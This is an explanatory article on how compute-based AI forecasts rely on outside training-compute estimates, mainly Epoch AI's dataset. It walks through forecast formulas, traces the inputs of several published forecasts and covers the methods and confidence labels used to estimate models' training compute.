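# How compute-based AI forecasts depend on outside estimates of training compute

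## What a compute-based forecast is and who supplies its numbers

A compute-based forecast predicts how AI will develop from how much computation developers use to train models. The forecaster estimates how much computation went into training the largest existing models, assumes a yearly growth rate, and calculates when a future model will reach some larger amount. Other compute-based forecasts predict how many models will exceed a given amount, or what a model trained with that amount will be able to do. People use the results to debate when AI will master particular tasks and to evaluate laws that apply to models based on their training compute.

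The arithmetic is simple, but the inputs are harder to get because most leading developers do not publish their training figures. Forecasters therefore use outside estimates, usually from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute.

### FLOP and training compute

Training compute is the total number of operations used to train one model. Forecasters measure it in FLOP, or floating-point operations. Each is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. During training, chips repeatedly run examples through the model, measure how far its output is from the desired one, and adjust the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour). The largest totals have 27 digits, so forecasters write them as powers of ten and call a factor of ten an order of magnitude. FLOP is a number of operations, so a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second.

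Even a simple count of operations depends on conventions. Epoch AI counts a multiplication followed by an addition as two FLOP, even when a chip performs both in one step. It also counts an operation on 16-bit numbers the same as one on more precise 32-bit numbers. Chips run 16-bit operations faster, so a developer who switches to lower precision can perform more FLOP on the same hardware in the same time.

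Training compute also leaves out much of what it takes to build a model, such as trial runs and abandoned experiments. The share left out varies too much for a fixed multiplier to convert training compute into a company's total effort. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025), a yearly scoring of AI companies on what they disclose, reproduces cost breakdowns from two developers. IBM put the total cost of its Granite 3 8B model at about $10 million, including $2 million for the final pre-training run (the long first phase, on general data). At Writer, which sells AI to businesses, the final run accounted for roughly 80% of the cost.

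### Why forecasters start from compute

Progress in machine learning depends on compute, data and better algorithms. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, chose to study compute because it is the "most readily quantified factor" of the three. Compute can be used to compare a program from the 1950s with a modern chatbot, while no test of ability applies to both. They also found its growth "astonishingly regular over time", and extrapolation depends on a regular trend.

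A regular trend in compute is useful for forecasting only if compute affects what models can do. The evidence that it does is fairly strong for the best models. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) divides the benchmark scores of language models into the parts due to scale, to methods shared across the field and to the know-how of single companies. At the frontier, the share due to scale rose over time from 77% to 88%, while the training compute of the top models grew nearly 5,000-fold. Among smaller, efficient models, compute fell but scores still rose slightly, from 16.6% to 18.0%, because methods improved. Compute is therefore a decent guide to what the best model will be able to do, but a poor guide to how little compute another developer will need to match it a year later.

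### The formulas

Two identities connect training compute to things an outsider can hope to find out. The first works from hardware:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation × training time

Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves during the run. Chips lose time waiting for data from memory and from each other, and Epoch AI gives 30–50% as typical for large runs. Its worked example estimates the training compute of iGPT-L, a version of ImageGPT, the image-generating model that OpenAI released in 2020. OpenAI reported that the run took the equivalent of about 2,500 days on a single V100 chip. Epoch AI assumed a utilisation of 0.3 and 16-bit numbers, for which the V100's peak speed is 125 × 10^12 FLOP per second. Multiplying the 2,500 days by 86,400 seconds per day, the peak speed and the utilisation gives 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

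The second identity works from money:

training compute = spending × FLOP per dollar

Suppose a chip rents for $2 an hour, has a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second and runs at 40% utilisation. It performs 1.44 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour, so a dollar buys 7.2 × 10^17 FLOP and a budget of $100 million buys 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP. This calculation treats spending as the rental bill for one run. The purchase price of a cluster covers hardware that will train many models, so a forecaster who works from that price has to multiply it by the speed that a dollar buys, and then by the length of the run.

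Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) is a forecast of this second type. It projects the purchase price of the cluster behind each year's largest training run, its hardware's speed per dollar and the duration of the run, and multiplies the three. It then assumes that smaller models will be distributed below that maximum as they have been since 2010, and counts how many exceed a threshold. If past trends hold, the largest cluster will cost $200 billion by 2030, and 235 notable models will have passed 10^26 FLOP. The count is 61 in a conservative scenario and 528 in an aggressive one. The European Union's AI Act uses a lower threshold, 10^25 FLOP, to identify models that pose "systemic risks".

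Because the identities are products, their growth rates also multiply. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard last updated in November 2026, puts annual growth at 3.5-fold for training cost and 1.49-fold for chip performance per dollar. Multiplying the two gives 5.2-fold annual growth in training compute, close to the fivefold growth that the dashboard gives for frontier language models. The chip figure starts in 2023 and the compute figure in 2020, so the match is less close than it looks.

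Many forecasts add a third relation, to allow for better methods:

effective compute = training compute × gain from algorithmic progress

Algorithmic progress is the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. If training compute grows fivefold in a year and new methods cut the requirement to a third, effective compute grows fifteenfold. This multiplication treats the two factors as independent, but they may not be. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), some innovations save far more compute in large models than in small ones, so part of the measured progress in algorithms comes from bigger training runs. The move to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and a better balance between model size and amount of data could together account for most of the gains between 2017 and 2023. The measured rate also depends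 on which older model serves as the baseline. If algorithmic progress does depend partly on scale, slower growth in training compute would slow it too, and a forecast that holds the algorithmic rate steady would overestimate effective compute.

The simplest forecast of all needs only a starting level, a target and a growth factor. After *t* years of steady growth, compute equals the current level times the growth factor to the power *t*. Set that equal to the target and solve for *t*:

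years until target = log(target ÷ current compute) ÷ log(yearly growth factor)

Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If compute starts there and grows fivefold a year, the time to reach a target 100 times larger, 5 × 10^28 FLOP, is the logarithm of 100 divided by the logarithm of 5. In base 10 (any base works), that is 2 / 0.70, or about 2.9 years.

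The forecast counts forward from the model's release date. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, so the forecast date is around May 2028. Someone who did the same calculation in December 2026 and mistakenly counted from then would get October 2029.

There may also be training runs larger than the largest known one, but with no settled compute figure. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, estimates that the largest models of 2026 used about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, with Anthropic's Mythos 5 as the probable example. Starting from that level in June 2026 moves the target date to September 2028. This is later than the date calculated from Grok 4, despite the higher starting level, because fivefold growth from Grok 4 would have produced an even larger model by June 2026.

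The growth factor must measure the same quantity as the starting level. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, gives 3.3-fold yearly growth since 2022 for the world's total AI computing capacity, which is used to serve users and run experiments as well as to train the largest models. Using 3.3 in the formula by mistake would lengthen the estimated wait for a hundredfold increase from 2.9 years to 3.9. Effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, so a hundredfold increase in it takes only 1.7 years. A forecaster who applies that growth rate to a target measured in plain FLOP will therefore get too short a wait.

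### Why the inputs come from third parties

Any developer could state how much compute it used to train its model, but few do. Of the 13 companies that Wan and colleagues scored in 2025, only IBM and Writer disclosed the compute of their final training run. OpenAI and Anthropic met none of the index's nine criteria on compute, which include basic facts such as the type and number of chips. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, reported 6 × 10^23 FLOP for its model in 2024 but gave no figure in 2025. Wan and colleagues suspect that companies investing heavily in computing regard it as a competitive advantage and deliberately withhold this information.

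Forecasts depend heavily on the few largest models, but Wan and colleagues found that the models thought to have used the most compute come from the most secretive developers. They had to rely on Epoch AI's estimates to identify those models. The AI Index has the same problem when it compares countries. Its charts show American models using more compute than Chinese ones, but it says the comparison for recent years is not fully substantiated because the American developers have not reported their figures.

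### Epoch AI's dataset

Epoch AI's AI Models dataset began as the data for a 2022 paper by Sevilla and colleagues, which recorded the training compute of 123 milestone systems. An influential 2018 OpenAI analysis had used 15. The dataset has since grown to more than 3,700 models, the oldest from the 1950s, according to Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, which draws on a copy retrieved on 26 November 2026. Many of the models have no compute figure. Each model's record has fields for its developer, date, number of parameters, training data and compute, and notes on how Epoch AI arrived at the numbers.

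When a developer reports a model's training compute, Epoch AI records that figure. Otherwise it estimates the compute from the hardware, from the model's size and data or, when little else is available, from the model's benchmark scores. Each record has a confidence label for how far off the values might be, from a factor of 3 for "Confident" to about 30 for "Speculative". OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4, which many trend charts include, is labeled "Speculative" because its estimate relies on secondhand reports about the hardware and the length of the training run.

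The dataset is widely used partly because it is convenient. Epoch AI lets anyone use and redistribute it under a Creative Commons licence, provided they give credit. A weekly automated search looks for new models, staff add others by hand, and major releases should appear within two weeks. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025), the documentation for the dataset, says the downloadable file is updated daily. Because Epoch AI adds old models as well as new ones, a forecaster who downloads the file in March and again in September will be working with different data, even for past years. Definitions also change. The Epoch AI changelog shows that the confidence labels took on their present meaning, as 90% intervals, in June 2024, and that staff clarified which models count as frontier models in May 2025.

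Other organisations build on the same dataset. The AI Index takes its charts of notable models from a snapshot of 12 February 2026, and warns that its yearly counts may differ from those in the previous edition. Our World in Data republishes the figures in its own charts, one of which colours each model by whether the developer reported the compute or Epoch AI estimated it. Epoch AI says the UK government cites its research, and its own forecasts also start from the dataset. If several of these sources give the same growth rate, their agreement does not confirm it, because they are repeating one measurement.

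A forecast can also depend on a dataset for the definition of what it predicts. Epoch AI states that its forecast of model counts covers only models that would qualify for its own notable-models list after release. In May 2025 it knew of at least 324 models that had probably passed 10^23 FLOP, and only 156 of them met its notability criteria. A reader who takes the projection for a count of all large models will get a number that is too low by a factor of about two at that threshold, even if every estimate in the dataset is correct.

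The Grok 4 example has the same mixture. The formula is plain algebra, and the hundredfold target is the forecaster's choice. The largest training runs have grown enormously, and no plausible revision of the data would overturn that finding. But 5 × 10^26 is an outside estimate of one company's run, and "fivefold a year" depends on which models count as frontier models and the year the trend line begins. Anyone who builds or judges a compute-based forecast therefore has to ask which parts of the result are findings about AI and which follow from how Epoch AI chose and counted models and estimated their compute.

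## Trace each input of the forecast to its source

A reader can separate findings about AI from choices about data by tracing each number in the forecast back to whoever first measured, disclosed or guessed it. The result is a short table showing how much of the forecast comes from Epoch AI, how much from other outside datasets and estimates, and how much from the forecaster's own judgement.

### The procedure

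1. List every numerical input, including starting levels, growth rates, shares and the years over which the forecaster measured a trend. Next to each number, write what it measures. "Compute growth" can refer to the largest training run, one company's chips or all the AI chips in the world.
2. Follow each citation back until it ends at a company's disclosure, a chip's specifications, a press report, an estimate or a guess. Check at every step that the number still measures the same thing.
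3. Record the date of the data. If the forecaster gives none, the publication date is the latest it can be.
4. Mark the inputs that share an ancestor, meaning that their citations lead back to the same measurement or dataset.
5. Mark the inputs that the forecaster chose by judgement, such as the weights for combining two sources or a ceiling on spending.

The date of the database copy matters even for past trends. Epoch AI found that the number of notable models per year started falling earlier in a year-old copy of its database than in the current one. Some models are added years after release, for example because they qualify only once they reach 1,000 citations, so the counts for the most recent years are always lower than they will be later.

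### A worked example: Kumar and Manning

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models will exceed two training compute thresholds used in government rules, 10^25 FLOP in the EU's AI Act and 10^26 FLOP in the AI Diffusion Framework, a set of US export rules. They project how fast total training compute will grow, divide each year's total among models of different sizes, and count the models above each threshold. By the end of 2028, they expect 103–306 models above 10^25 FLOP and 45–148 above 10^26 FLOP (90% intervals). When they published in April 2025, the counts were about 30 and 2.

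Their growth rate has two main sources. From Epoch AI's database they calculate that training compute grew 6.3-fold a year between 2017 and 2023. For the supply of chips they turn to a supplement to AI 2027, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress. In that supplement, Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, projects that the world's stock of AI chips, measured by processing performance, will grow 2.25-fold a year through 2027. The full trace looks like this:

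| Input | Value | Where the trace ends | Judgement involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past growth in training compute | 6.3-fold a year | Epoch AI's records | Choice of 2017–2023 |
| Growth in the world's AI chip stock | 2.25-fold a year | Dean, and Epoch AI for one factor | Dean's view of chip supply |
| Growth in compute for AI workloads | 3.4-fold a year | Dean's figure for the leading AI company | Use of the rate for a different quantity |
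| Median future growth | 4.1-fold a year | The rates above | How to combine them |
| Division of compute among model sizes | Similar to the past | Epoch AI's records | That the pattern will last |
| Models above the thresholds in April 2025 | About 30 and 2 | Epoch AI's records | None |
| Thresholds | 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP | EU and US rules | None by the forecasters |

The growth rate of 6.3-fold a year depends on the years that Kumar and Manning chose. They also mention a slower rate of 4–5-fold a year over the past decade, from a 2024 analysis by Epoch AI that used the same database. That analysis leaves out AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two game-playing systems from 2017 with exceptionally large training runs. A trace of any trend that starts in 2017 should record whether the data include those two systems, because including them raises the starting level and lowers the growth rate.

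Dean's growth rate of 2.25-fold a year is only partly independent evidence. Dean derives it from the supply of chips, multiplying a 1.35-fold yearly gain in chip efficiency by a 1.65-fold yearly rise in chip production, but the 1.35 is Epoch AI's historical trend. Both growth rates therefore depend on Epoch AI, which a reader who traced the 2.25 only as far as Dean would not notice.

The overlap matters little here. Dean also checked the 1.35 figure against reported and rumoured specifications of Nvidia chips. Between the H100 and the planned R200, speed rises sixfold and chip area 2.4-fold, so speed per unit of area rises 2.5-fold over three years, or about 1.35-fold a year. Even if Epoch AI raised its trend from 1.35 to 1.45, the growth of the chip stock would rise only from about 2.2-fold to 2.4-fold a year.

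The 1.65 is a bigger factor and mostly Dean's judgement. Chipmakers need fast memory and the advanced packaging that connects it to processors. The main suppliers of both were planning to grow about 1.6-fold a year. Dean expected them to double their capacity each year instead, then divided that doubling by 1.2 because newer chips are harder to make.

The 3.4 also comes from Dean, but Kumar and Manning use it for AI workloads in general, while Dean uses it for the leading AI company alone. Dean gets it by multiplying the 2.25-fold growth of the world's stock by a 1.5-fold yearly rise in that company's share. Epoch AI likewise finds that the frontier labs have been adding compute faster than the industry as a whole. The share cannot keep rising at that rate. Dean puts OpenAI's share at 5% at the end of 2024, and growing 1.5-fold a year, it would reach 100% in a little over seven years. Kumar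 and Manning's figure may still happen to be about right for the recent past, because the world's total capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI.

The 4.1 is itself a judgement, even though every rate that went into it has a citation. The ordinary average of 6.3 and 2.25 is 4.3, and the geometric mean, which suits rates that multiply, is 3.8. A forecaster could defend either. This is probably the judgement that matters most, because over five years, growth of 6.3-fold a year multiplies compute by about 9,900, while 2.25-fold growth multiplies it by 58.

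Kumar and Manning use only one outside source that is largely independent of Epoch AI, and it affects their estimate of how fast total compute grows. The other half of their method, converting total compute into a number of models, relies entirely on Epoch AI's records.

### Epoch AI's own forecast of model counts

About a month after Kumar and Manning, Epoch AI published its forecast of model counts based on cluster spending, with an online tool for exploring the results. Epoch AI expects about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, about 80 by the start of 2028 and over 200 by the start of 2030.

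The two forecasts can be compared by treating the start of one year as the end of the year before. Kumar and Manning's central figure for the end of 2026 is 24, and Epoch AI's is 30. For the end of 2027, the figures are 47 and 80. The 2026 figures are very close relative to Epoch AI's range for that date, which runs from 10 in its conservative scenario to 80 in its aggressive one. The gap widens later, and Epoch AI's forecast, which rises from 80 to over 200, passes near the top of Kumar and Manning's interval for the end of 2028.

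The two counts may also differ in what they include. Epoch AI covers only notable models, and it counts a base model and its later refinements as one model. For example, its projection counts DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model because DeepSeek built R1 by further training V3.

Epoch AI's method has six inputs, and the trace is short:

| Input | Median assumption | Where the trace ends |
|---|---|---|
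| Spending on the largest cluster | About threefold growth a year | Epoch AI's trend in training compute |
| Hardware speed per dollar | 1.3-fold growth a year | Epoch AI's hardware data |
| Length of the largest run | 100 days, growing 13% a year at first | Recent runs, such as those for Grok-3 and GPT-4, and Epoch AI's trend |
| Notable models per year | 18% growth a year | Epoch AI's records since 2010 |
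| Models with over a tenth of the largest run's compute | 11% growth a year | Epoch AI's records since 2010 |
| Spread of compute across models | Same shape as in the past | Epoch AI's records for 2010–2024 |

Epoch AI derived the threefold growth in spending from its own trend in training compute, not from spending data such as company accounts or the price of clusters. It divided the 4.6-fold growth in compute by the growth in hardware and in the length of runs, which leaves about 3.1. Multiplying the three factors together again just returns the original 4.6, so the spending input adds no independent evidence about compute growth. If the compute trend is wrong, the spending trend is wrong by the same factor.

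Recalculating the inputs also shows that the later years of Epoch AI's spending projection depend on past growth and on a judgement about electricity supply, which the term "historical trend" obscures. The projection starts from a cluster of about $3 billion at the beginning of 2025 and reaches $200 billion by 2030, which takes growth of about 2.3-fold a year. Threefold growth for five years would give over $700 billion. Part of the difference comes from a check on electricity. An earlier version of the median scenario implied more power for AI training in 2030 than Epoch AI thought reasonable, so it sensibly cut spending in that year from roughly $300 billion to $200 billion.

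Staff opinion is another input to the forecast. In March 2025, 13 Epoch AI employees gave their own forecasts of future spending and of the number of models near the frontier, and the chosen scenarios are close to their average answers. Epoch AI treats this agreement as a sign that the scenarios match its researchers' judgement. The agreement is a weak check on the data, because the same people work with the database every day.

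### Why agreement between them is weak confirmation

If two forecasters work separately and get 24 and 30, we may have reason to trust both numbers more, but how much more depends on where their errors come from. Suppose both forecasts contain a shared error *S* from the database, and each also has its own error, *A* or *B*, from its method. One forecast is off by *S* + *A* and the other by *S* + *B*, so the gap between them is *A* − *B*. Because the shared error cancels out, we can't learn anything about it from the size of the gap.

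Averaging the forecasts does not remove the shared error either. If two equally good forecasts have fully independent errors, their average has a typical error 29% smaller than either forecast alone. If shared error makes up 80% of each forecast's error variance, the reduction is only 5%. Nobody has measured this share for these two forecasts, but the traces suggest that it is large for the conversion of compute into model counts and smaller for the growth rate.

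Both forecasts take the spread of compute across models from past records. Epoch AI found that using the pattern from one unusual year instead of another could change its predicted counts by up to a factor of two. A systematic error in the compute estimates would also affect both forecasts. If Epoch AI's figures for secretive developers were half the true values, the forecasts would still agree with each other, but both would predict too few models above 10^26 FLOP.

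Epoch AI tested its method by fitting it to data up to 2022 and predicting the number of new models in 2024. The prediction was off by 5 models on average across four compute thresholds, and by 8.5 when the data stopped in 2019. This is useful evidence that the trends are stable enough to extrapolate. But the actual 2024 counts came from the same database as the trend, so the test could not reveal an error shared by all of its records.

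The similar counts for 2026 are still useful evidence, because Kumar and Manning work down from total compute while Epoch AI works from the largest run. The agreement makes an arithmetic error less likely and suggests that the choice of method matters little over two years. The teams were not fully isolated, though. Epoch AI thanks Romeo Dean, whose chip forecast Kumar and Manning used, for comments on a draft.

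A stronger test would compare forecasts whose compute figures come from different sources. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), for instance, builds its compute series from OpenAI's spending and forecasts.

### The AI Futures Model

More elaborate forecasts have many inputs besides compute, and anyone tracing them has to find out how many of those inputs depend on compute. The AI Futures Model, from the group behind AI 2027, the AI Futures Project, predicts when AI will take over AI research. It has 33 parameters, according to *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a note from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models.

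*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (December 2025) explains how the forecast's inputs fit together. The model starts from METR's measurements of time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that an AI can complete. It extrapolates them to estimate how much effective compute is needed for an "Automated Coder", an AI that could replace a developer's entire coding staff. It then uses yearly figures for the leading developer's compute and human workforce to project when that developer will reach this level, allowing progress to speed up as AI does more of the research.

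Several parts of the model use compute as an input, because the developer needs it to train models, run researchers' experiments and run the AI coders. With median parameters, the December model predicted a superhuman coder, a similar but somewhat stronger milestone, in December 2031, while the group's previous model predicted January 2027. The largest part of the delay, about two years, came from a lower estimate of how much AI speeds up research before that milestone. Slower projected growth in compute and staff accounts for about one year, and the need for experiment compute for about another.

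Several inputs do not depend on compute data at all:

- the time-horizon scores, which come from testing models on tasks;
- the time horizon that an Automated Coder would need, which is a guess;
- the size of the developer's human workforce;
- how much more a top researcher learns from an experiment than a median one.

Other parameters also depend on compute estimates, though no FLOP figure appears beside them. One is the speed at which AI improves at "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. The model defines this speed as improvement per increase in effective compute, so if the historical compute figures are wrong, the speed is wrong too. The link between time horizon and effective compute would be wrong for the same reason.

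The forecast moved several times in 2026, mostly for reasons unrelated to compute data. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, after changes to the time-horizon data and to the requirement assumed for the Automated Coder. By August the modellers could also set that requirement from AI companies' revenue or from how much AI speeds up programmers. They had not updated the compute series since December 2025, so a trace of the August version should still date the series to December 2025.

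The forecast changed most in November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that an AI able to replace all human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027. Their main reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, largely because of AI. From this they calculated that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. In August, they had put the chance of that much acceleration by November below 4%, even in their most aggressive forecast.

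Tracing only the compute inputs would therefore miss the evidence that moved this forecast most. That evidence also comes from overlapping sources. One of the simpler methods in the November update extrapolates a graph from Anthropic showing how much of its research and development it has automated. METR's estimate also concerns Anthropic, so if that company is unusual, both results will be off in the same direction. Another method uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines benchmark scores, so the forecast again depends on Epoch AI, through a different dataset.

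METR's model has only eight parameters, and its median date for AI doing more than 99% of AI research and development is late 2032, within a year of the December model's date for a superhuman coder. But METR's result assumes that compute keeps growing at its current rate, and METR built the model partly as a simpler alternative to the AI Futures Model. The similar dates are some evidence that the extra 25 parameters matter less than one might expect, but they are hardly evidence that the compute inputs are right.

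### Signs of a poor trace

An undated growth rate credited to "Epoch AI" is hard to check. Epoch AI gave 4–5-fold yearly growth in its 2024 analysis, 4.6-fold in its May 2025 model counts and fivefold on its dashboard in November 2026. A reader who sees "about five" cannot tell which of these the forecaster used, or which models and years it covers. Old inputs can also make a forecasting method look worse than it is. The Takeoff Speeds model originally gave 2040 as the date for human-level AI, but with newer data it gives a date in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

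Secondary citations are harder to notice. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which projects the growth of the world's AI compute, says it draws heavily on Dean's April 2025 forecast for the AI Futures Project, so citing both for the same trend amounts to citing one source twice. Similarly, the AI Index and Epoch AI both give 3.3-fold growth in world capacity for the same period, so they should count as one source until the AI Index's citation shows otherwise.

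However, two forecasts can contain the same number without having taken it from the same source. Europe 2031 gives 3.4-fold as the historical growth of all AI compute, while Dean's 3.4 is a projection for one company. The 4.1 in Kumar and Manning's forecast is growth in compute, but a 4.1 in the AI Futures Project's December 2025 description is the yearly growth of AI companies' revenue, which comes from another Epoch AI dataset.

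## Check how each model's training compute was estimated

Most of the citations in these forecasts lead to a figure in Epoch AI's dataset, so the next step is to find out how Epoch AI estimated it. Each model's record has fields for the estimation method, notes on training compute and a confidence label. Epoch AI counts the operations that training required, calculates compute from the chips used and how long they ran, or infers it from the model's benchmark scores. Estimates based on benchmark scores have larger errors and are unsuitable for some purposes because they rely on the finished model's performance, while the other two methods use facts about the training run.

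### Counting operations

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, so running the model forward costs about 2 FLOP per parameter. Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how to adjust the model. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains why this costs about twice as much as the forward pass. Each layer needs two calculations, one for how the error depends on its parameters and one for how it depends on its inputs, and each is about as large as the forward pass. The total is 6 FLOP per parameter per token:

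training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

If the developer runs through the same data twice, the tokens count twice.

Many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design, which sends each token through only a few of the model's sub-networks. For these models, the formula should use only the active parameters, meaning those that process a given token. For a model with a trillion parameters, of which 50 billion are active, using the total would make the estimate 20 times too high. If a developer publishes only the total, the estimator has to guess the active share.

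The formula is a shortcut for adding up the operations in every layer. Epoch AI does the full sum for the original transformer, a translation model that Google researchers published in 2017. One token takes 3.1 × 10^8 FLOP in the forward pass, and training processed 25,000 tokens in each of 300,000 steps. Multiplying these and tripling the result to include the backward pass gives 7.0 × 10^18 FLOP. The shortcut, applied to all 213 million parameters, gives 9.6 × 10^18, which is 37% too high. The difference comes mostly from the 62 million parameters in tables that turn words into numbers, because looking up an entry takes no arithmetic. Without those parameters, the shortcut gives 6.8 × 10^18. The shortcut is more accurate for today's largest models because such tables are a tiny share of their parameters.

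Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it has enough information, because hardware estimates usually require a guess about utilisation. But counting requires the number of parameters and the amount of training data, and the most secretive developers publish neither.

### Working from the hardware

Developers rarely report everything the hardware method needs: the number of chips, the training time, the peak speed per chip and the utilisation. For iGPT-L, OpenAI gave only the type of chip and the total chip time. Epoch AI assumed that training used 16-bit numbers, because a large company trained the model in 2020, and that utilisation was 0.3. It estimated 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. A utilisation of 0.5, at the top of the typical range, would raise the estimate to 1.35 × 10^22 FLOP.

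Utilisation is almost always an assumption. Epoch AI lists a value for only 63 of its 3,731 models. Published measurements vary, and Epoch AI's guide to estimation cites 25% for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and 56.5% for LaMDA, a Google chatbot model. But a wrong guess within the typical range of 30–50% changes the estimate by less than a factor of two.

The number format can affect the estimate more. A chip's specifications list different peak speeds for different formats, and using the wrong one can greatly increase the error. Researchers trained MedBERT, a medical language model, for one week on a single V100 but did not report the format or whether they used the chip's specialised matrix units. Epoch AI says these details could change the estimate fourfold.

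If the paper doesn't name the chip, the guide suggests using the average speed of the chips that other researchers used that year. That may be acceptable for one small model among hundreds, but not for a frontier model that sets the starting level of a forecast.

Meta published enough about Llama 2-70B, an open model from 2023, for Epoch AI to use both methods:

| Method | Inputs | Result |
|---|---|---|
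| Hardware | 1,720,320 hours on A100 chips, peak speed 3.12 × 10^14 FLOP per second, utilisation 0.40 | 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Counting operations | 6 × 70 billion parameters × 2 trillion tokens | 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP |

The operation count is 9% higher than the other estimate. The two would be equal at a utilisation of about 0.43, which is well within the normal range. Their agreement is good evidence that both methods work when the developer publishes the details. Epoch AI records 8.1 × 10^23, which is between the two estimates.

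The record also gives a utilisation of 41.92%, which Epoch AI apparently calculated from its compute estimate. Dividing that estimate, 8.1 × 10^23, by the number of operations the chips could have done at peak speed in the reported hours gives exactly 41.92%, so a reader cannot use the utilisation to check the estimate.

### Inferring compute from benchmark scores

For many closed models, outsiders know neither the size of the model nor the hardware. What they do have is benchmark scores, and models trained with more compute tend to score higher. Epoch AI uses this relationship in reverse:

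1. It collects benchmark scores for models whose training compute it already knows.
2. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve that relates score to compute.
3. It reads off the curve how much compute corresponds to the closed model's score.
4. It repeats this for every benchmark with a score and takes the median.

Epoch AI then adjusts the estimate if it knows anything about the developer's computing resources. To test the method, it hid the known compute of some models and estimated it from their scores. Epoch AI reports that the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0. For Llama 3.1 405B, the method gave 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP instead of the true 3.8 × 10^25. The largest error listed was for DeepSeek-V2, where the method gave 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP instead of 1.0 × 10^24.

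The curve overestimated DeepSeek-V2's training compute because it converts a high score into a large amount of compute, and DeepSeek's unusually good methods achieved a high score with little. Estimates for newer models also tend to be too high, because methods improve across the whole field. Epoch AI reduced this problem by limiting the curves to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family, but did not eliminate it, so it did not impute a figure for Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro.

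It also does not use the method for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Part of their score comes from the compute they use while answering, and part from a type of training that improves scores with little compute. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), a model given this training can reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute. A curve fitted to older models would therefore overestimate a reasoning model's compute by up to about ten times. Forecasters most want to know about the leading models, but the method is least useful for these because almost all of them now reason this way.

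### What the confidence labels mean

Each label stands for a 90% interval around the recorded value. If the labels are well calibrated, the true value falls inside the interval for nine records in ten.

| Label | Margin either way | Typical case |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | about 3 times | The developer reports the figure, or only utilisation is missing |
| Likely | 10 times | An ambiguous detail, such as MedBERT's number format |
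| Speculative | about 31 times | Most of the inputs are plausible ranges |

The margins apply both above and below the estimate, so the top of a Speculative interval is nearly 1,000 times the bottom. How much these margins could change a forecast's date depends on how the forecast uses the estimate.

Each label covers training compute, number of parameters and size of the training data, and Epoch AI sets it by the most uncertain of the three. A model with well-documented compute could therefore have a poor label because nobody knows how much data it was trained on. This should not happen often, since Epoch AI notes that compute is typically the least certain of the three.

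GPT-4's compute estimate is labelled Speculative because it relies on secondhand reports, but those reports are fairly specific. According to *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article from the AI news outlet Transformer, the research firm SemiAnalysis analysed leaked data suggesting that OpenAI used around 25,000 A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. At 30–50% utilisation, that gives 1.8–3.4 × 10^25 FLOP, and Epoch AI's estimate is 2.1 × 10^25. If the leaked data is right, the estimate is accurate to within a factor of two, but the label reflects the possibility that the data is wrong.

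Taken literally, though, the label would put GPT-4 anywhere between 7 × 10^23 and 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP. The upper end is higher than the estimate for Grok 4, which came out over two years later and used far newer hardware. The labels are broad categories, so if a forecast depends on one particular model, a range worked out from the notes is better than the label. Epoch AI has sometimes provided such ranges itself. A March 2026 copy of the data on DataHub, a site that republishes datasets, has separate columns for lower and upper bounds on training compute.

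It also matters which scale a label belongs to, because "Speculative" means different things on different scales. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of models above 10^25 FLOP uses the labels "High-precision", "Low-precision" and "Speculative" for its estimates. GPT-4 is "Low-precision" in that list, but the documentation gives it as an example of a "Speculative" record. A forecaster who combines the two scales could give GPT-4 the wrong margin of error.

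### How Epoch AI estimated the leading models of 2025 and 2026

The mid-2025 list contains 33 models. Only one of them, Inflection-2 from the start-up Inflection AI, has a figure that the developer reported directly. Eight have no numerical estimate at all, and nine of the remaining 25 rely at least partly on benchmark scores. The best-known models released in 2025 have some of the weakest evidence:

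| Model | Estimate (FLOP) | Basis | Grade on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-3 (xAI) | 4.6 × 10^26 | Training time, available chips, public statements | High-precision |
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | 1.5 × 10^26 | Comparison with earlier Claude models | Speculative |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | 6.4 × 10^25 | Benchmark scores | Low-precision |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 3.4 × 10^25 | Anthropic's comments on cost | Low-precision |
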